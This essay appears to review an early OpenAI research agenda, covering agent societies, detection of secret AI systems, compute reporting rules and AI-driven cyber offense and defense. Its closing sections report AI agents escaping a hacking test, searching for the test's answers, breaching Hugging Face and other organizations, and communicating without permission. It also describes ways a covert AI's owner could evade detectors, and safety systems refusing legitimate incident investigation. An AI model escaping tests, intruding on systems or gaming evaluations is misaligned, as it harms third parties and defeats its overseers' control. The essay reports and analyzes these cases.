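Berner and colleagues suggested that their methods could solve any two-team contest that a computer can simulate hundreds of thousands of times in parallel. Brockman went further, telling PCGamesInsider.biz that with a large enough simulation of a problem, "there's no barrier to what you can do with this." But most useful work has no opposing team, and much of it is hard to simulate.

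### Language from human text

Language turned out to be easier to learn from people. Mordatch and Abbeel had argued, reasonably, that systems trained on examples of human language do not learn that its purpose is to help people coordinate. But agents that invent a language can talk only about what is in their world, so they need a richer world to say anything more interesting, and people can't understand them without a translation. Human text already covers an enormous range of subjects. Mordatch and Abbeel hoped to add exposure to human language later.

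Sutskever saw promise in text while he was still promoting self-play. He gave a lecture at MIT on February 1, 2018, the day after Brockman's email about the "credible path". *Ilya Sutskever*, an online summary of the lecture, reports that he predicted larger language models would achieve surprising results. That December, Altman told Musk that OpenAI was making "fast progress on language" and hoped to generate short stories and build a good dialogue bot the next year. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable short articles, two months before OpenAI Five beat OG.

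Sutskever told Patel in a November 2025 interview that self-play had appealed to him as a way to make models from compute alone, but that competition between agents develops too narrow a set of skills, such as negotiation and strategy. He thought self-play had survived in other forms, such as having one model look for mistakes in another's work. Large-scale reinforcement learning also survived, but on contest problems, tests rather than rival agents supplied the challenge.

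### Societies of language-model agents

Language models also made it much easier to fill a simulated world with varied characters. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 of them in a small virtual town. The researchers wrote a short description of each character, and ChatGPT decided what the character did. A program recorded each agent's experiences as sentences and retrieved the ones that were recent, important and relevant to the current situation. The model periodically drew broader conclusions from these memories. The researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. That agent and its friends invited 12 others, and five came.

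*AgentSociety* (2025), by Jinghua Piao and colleagues, scaled this up to more than 10,000 agents and 5 million interactions. The researchers used it to study political polarization, the spread of inflammatory messages, universal basic income and the effects of a hurricane, and reported that the outcomes matched findings about real people.

However, language models are trained on text about parties, polarization and hurricanes, so when they behave like real people, they may be reproducing what was in that text. The training data may also include published findings. This matters less to a social scientist who wants a cheap substitute for human subjects, provided it also works for questions nobody has studied. It matters more for the project in the post, which was about what agents would discover by interacting with each other.

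*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) suggests that imitation alone doesn't explain how such agents behave. In its experiment, agents could give up resources to benefit others. The most successful agents survived into the next generation, where newcomers could learn from their strategies. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative than societies of GPT-4o agents, although both models had presumably been trained on a great deal of writing about cooperation. Both the interaction over generations and the tendencies each model had acquired in training affected the outcome.

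Agents with real tools and no script have looked less capable. AI Digest had been running a group of language-model agents for months, giving them a new goal each week, and in August 2025 it let them pursue whatever they liked. According to AI Digest's summary, written by a language model, one agent completed an eight-article newsletter, but the group spent most of the week documenting software bugs that were probably its own mistakes. Those models are well over a year old, and newer agents can organize themselves more effectively, as some agents at OpenAI did in 2026 when they communicated without permission.

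Societies like these can have thousands of members with a wide variety of goals. They only partly meet the requirement for long-term learning, because the agents usually accumulate notes and memories while the underlying network stays the same. No large simulated society of this kind meets the requirement to discover language, because the agents are fluent in human languages from the start. Mordatch and Abbeel's agents did develop their own language, but there was little in their world to communicate about.

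## Detecting secret AI systems and defending against AI-assisted hackers

The post's two remaining problems concern protection against other people's AI. The first was to detect a secret AI breakthrough, which Sutskever and colleagues hoped to do by looking for traces its use might leave in places such as financial markets and online games.

OpenAI's worry about secrecy has come true in a mild form. Leading AI companies now routinely have models that outsiders can't use, and some of these never go on sale. But the companies usually announce their strongest models or describe them later. No developer is publicly known to have hidden a breakthrough system and used it maliciously, though such a case could have gone unnoticed.

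### Why rare systems are hard to detect

A detector would have to look for results that no known person or program could produce. In a financial market, that might be a trader whose profits are too large and steady for the risks taken. In the news, it might be a campaign that seems to have more convincing writers than its sponsor could employ. Both signs can have ordinary explanations, such as luck, inside information or a large staff. The designer also has no past examples of covert systems to learn from, so the detector can only look for unusual behavior in general.

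Even a very accurate detector would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose a detector monitors 10,000 traders, companies and online accounts, one of which is using a covert system. It has a 99% chance of flagging that one and a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. It will probably catch the real one, but it will also flag about 100 of the 9,999 others. The chance that any given alarm is real is 0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99), or about 1%.

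Investigators could run a second test on everyone the first one flagged. A second test of equal accuracy would reduce the 100 false alarms to about one, but only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes, and an unusually gifted trader might set off both. The 99% figure is probably too high, because nobody can measure how often a detector catches covert systems without having some to test it on. An owner who knew about the detector could sometimes lose on purpose, or spread the activity over many accounts.

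### The mystery Go player

Five months after the post, DeepMind provided a real test of whether people could detect a secret AI system, when it tried out a new version of AlphaGo online without announcing it. From December 29, 2016 to January 4, 2017, the program played 60 fast games of Go against professionals on two Asian servers, under the names Magister and Master. It lost none of them and beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player.

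*Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo* (Bambusch, 2017) reports that observers soon suspected a program and grew more suspicious with every win. Master(P) played about ten games a day with little rest. Before the player's identity was revealed, Kotaku Australia reported that Ali Jabarin, a European professional, was certain that an AI was behind the account. The winning streak was far stronger evidence than an alarm from the imaginary detector. Even a player who beat top professionals 80% of the time would have only about one chance in 650,000 of winning 60 games in a row.

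Observers could not tell whose program it was. Google, DeepMind's parent company, was the obvious suspect, but Kotaku Australia thought it unlikely that a company that had publicized AlphaGo's matches so heavily would do this unannounced. Google also already had two accounts reserved on the main servers. Other candidates included a Japanese program and projects in South Korea and at the technology companies Tencent and Acer. The Japanese program's makers had rated it about 500 Elo points below AlphaGo, which meant it could expect to win about one game in 20 against AlphaGo. Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players* reported that many observers nevertheless suspected that another team had caught up.

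Some of the clues were misleading. Jabarin had received a polite message declining a match, and someone had offered about $14,000 to any professional who could beat the account. Kotaku Australia took both as signs that a person might be involved. The reward seems to have been the one Chinese professional Gu Li offered after losing.

On January 4, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, confirmed that the accounts were AlphaGo's, in a statement reproduced in American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017). The case was also unusually easy, because anyone could study the games, and people already knew how strong the best humans were and that AlphaGo existed. The owner was playing to win and had no reason to stay hidden for long. Investigators would have none of these advantages against someone manipulating a market.

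OpenAI is not known to have started a project on detecting secret AI systems. The closest thing is its series of reports on misuse, which *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described a year after the first report. These reports mostly concern people who use OpenAI's own models for scams, propaganda or hacking. OpenAI can examine those users' accounts and conversations, but not those of people using a secret model on somebody else's computers.

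### Tracking compute and requiring disclosure

Later proposals aim to detect powerful AI while it is being developed, rather than through its effects. One is to track compute, because training a leading model takes too many chips to hide easily. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. A high-end chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need almost 800 years to reach it, so finishing in a month would take about 10,000 such chips, a building to house them and a large supply of electricity.

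The United States had a reporting rule of this kind for a little over a year. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In the EU, developers have had to notify the European Commission since August 2025 when a general-purpose model's training passes 10²⁵ operations. The EU law covers models offered on the European market, so a developer that keeps its model secret elsewhere has little reason to comply.

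Even complete records of who owns the chips would show only who could train a powerful model. The largest owners run thousands of legitimate jobs, and a secret project could be hidden among them. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a fixed compute threshold would miss more systems over time. A thief who copies a finished model doesn't need the compute to train one. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, adds that small, cheap models can match leading ones when they run inside more sophisticated software. If so, some dangerous systems would stay far below the threshold.

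The other approach is to make developers disclose what they use internally. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The public doesn't see these summaries. The EU's AI law exempts pre-release research, and lawyers disagree about how much internal use that exemption covers.

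The Frontier Act, proposed in the US Congress, would let the government suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's summer 2026 newsletter *AISN #78*. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily cooperated with the independent evaluator METR on its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from agents in use inside the four companies.

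These measures give governments and evaluators a better view of known developers, but the post was about an organization that hides its work. Such an organization would not volunteer for an assessment and might lie in a mandatory one. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Center for AI Safety notes that any collective agreement would need a way to verify that everyone complied. A good verification system would also make secret training harder, but nobody has one that works across companies and countries.

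### Automated defense before and after language models

DARPA, the US military's research agency, was already working on automated cyber-defense when the post appeared. One week later, on August 4, 2016, it held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. According to DARPA's *CGC*, more than 100 teams had entered and seven reached the final. Each finalist had built a system to find and repair flaws in software it had never seen, and to look for weaknesses in its opponents. The systems worked without human help on a closed network. They also earned points for keeping their software working, because otherwise the safest strategy would have been to turn everything off.

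The winner, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million and an invitation to play against human hackers at the DEF CON conference that week. It finished last, though it led some human teams at times. Mike Walker, who ran the challenge, had predicted a poor result but hoped that automation would someday give defenders "a chance at a fair fight", as DARPA (2016) reported. The finalists relied mainly on systematic analysis of programs rather than machine learning. The software ran on a simplified operating system built for the contest.

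OpenAI's first known work on the subject was about policy. *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), by Amodei and two colleagues, summarized a report that OpenAI had written with several outside institutions. In one of the report's scenarios, criminals use neural networks to create viruses that find their own ways into computers. The report recommended that AI researchers adopt practices from computer security, such as attacking their own systems to find weaknesses and reporting flaws confidentially. It also warned that AI would make it harder to tell who was behind an attack. It presented none of the defensive AI techniques that the 2016 post had called for.

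DARPA returned to the problem with its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025 and gave teams access to language models. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the final, in which seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. The systems examined real open-source software, such as the network tool curl, in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. Most systems combined fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs until something breaks, with a language model that read the code and suggested where to look.

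The scoring favored repairs. A patch that fixed a flaw without breaking the program earned up to six points, while an input that only proved the flaw existed earned up to two. Points for a correct answer fell by as much as half over the time allowed. The penalty for inaccuracy was mild. A system whose submissions were wrong half the time lost only 6% of its score on that task. Inaccuracy would probably matter more to volunteers who maintain real software, because they have to read every false report.

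The systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The rates in the semifinal a year earlier were 37% and 25%. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for real flaws. On average, a task cost about $152 and a patch took 45 minutes. OpenAI contributed $350,000 in credits for its models, as did Anthropic and Google. Most of the planted flaws resembled ones that people had found before, so the 18 real ones are better evidence that the systems were useful, although there is no way to know how many real flaws they missed.

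### OpenAI's security tools in 2026

By late 2026, OpenAI was selling the kind of defense it had called for in the post. Its Daybreak program includes Codex Security, which looks for flaws in a customer's code, writes patches and checks that they work. Daybreak Blue gives approved customers models for defensive work such as reviewing code and investigating incidents. Daybreak Red allows more dangerous work, such as simulated attacks. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the safeguards can include identity checks, agreed limits on what to test, and monitoring. The company had earlier offered defenders $10 million in credits, and in September it committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for those protecting essential services.

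GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, was OpenAI's fourth security model of the year. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on many servers. A July study with an earlier OpenAI model had produced fewer than a fifth as many working Linux attacks. Developers had been inspecting both programs for years, so the results are impressive, but they also show why OpenAI at first gave the model only to a few approved customers. Anthropic and Google have similar access programs for vetted defenders.

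### Whether hacking was an early use of AI

The post correctly predicted that people would use AI for hacking, but hacking was not "an early use of AI" on the most natural reading of that phrase. AI was translating text and recognizing faces long before there was good evidence of it running attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations that September. Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. A few of the attacks succeeded.

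Such attacks became much more common a year later. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The first well-documented campaign run mostly by AI came about nine years after OpenAI's post, and widespread use came after about ten.

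The forecast looks better if "AI" means agents that can carry out long tasks by themselves. Anthropic released Claude Code only in February 2025, about seven months before the attacks. Sutskever, Amodei and Altman may have had such agents in mind, since the rest of their list is also about very capable systems, but they didn't say so.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The Center for AI Safety argues that attackers generally have the advantage, and that it will probably take years to make computers secure enough to contain advanced AI. An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to protect everything. Finding a flaw doesn't help the defender until someone has written a patch and every affected organization has installed it. Meanwhile, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. They can also use downloadable models that have no effective restrictions.

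Defenders may have an advantage because they can run the same models as attackers on their own code before releasing it. They also have the full source code, which attackers often lack, and fixing a flaw stops every attacker from using it. The essay on Schneier's blog supports giving defenders the best available models, arguing that restrictions won't stop attackers. It also warns that newer models will be used to attack software written by older ones, so checking code once won't be enough.

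Defenders probably gain more from AI if they can find and install fixes quickly, and probably lose if they can't. A browser maker can update most of its users' computers within days, but a hospital may run old equipment for years. This view fits the National Cyber Security Centre's findings that the autumn attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

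### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, the post's two protective problems arose in a single incident, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the intrusion itself and credits a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts. The company then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. When it announced the breach on July 16, it was in much the same position as Go players had been with Master, able to say that an autonomous system had carried out the attack but not which model was involved or who was responsible.

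The company that owned the AI again identified it. On July 19, a security alert at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity on the company's systems. Investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its agents had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and searched for the test's answers. An undisclosed research model, which OpenAI never planned to release, was mainly responsible. The agents ran their code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

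This was a secret and highly capable system acting in the world, as OpenAI had feared in its post, but nobody at the company had told it to attack. Disclosure rules would have helped little, because OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing. One of its teams had seen unauthorized internet access in late May, but the people who later handled a related security problem didn't understand the significance of that access. OpenAI found afterwards that its existing monitoring of agents' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach if it had been running on those tests. In response to the incident, Anthropic checked its own records and found that Claude models had broken into three organizations during tests, beginning as early as April.

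Outsiders had trouble identifying the model even after OpenAI came forward. The essay on Schneier's blog called it "almost certainly GPT-6", but OpenAI (2026) said it was an internal prototype never meant for release.

Hugging Face first tried to investigate with leading commercial models. Reconstructing the attack meant giving them large numbers of real attack commands, and the models' safety systems, which couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker, blocked the requests. The company then turned to GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house. That August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that other defenders had also run into frequent refusals. OpenAI had a program that gave approved defenders fewer restrictions, but it added Hugging Face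 only after the breach.
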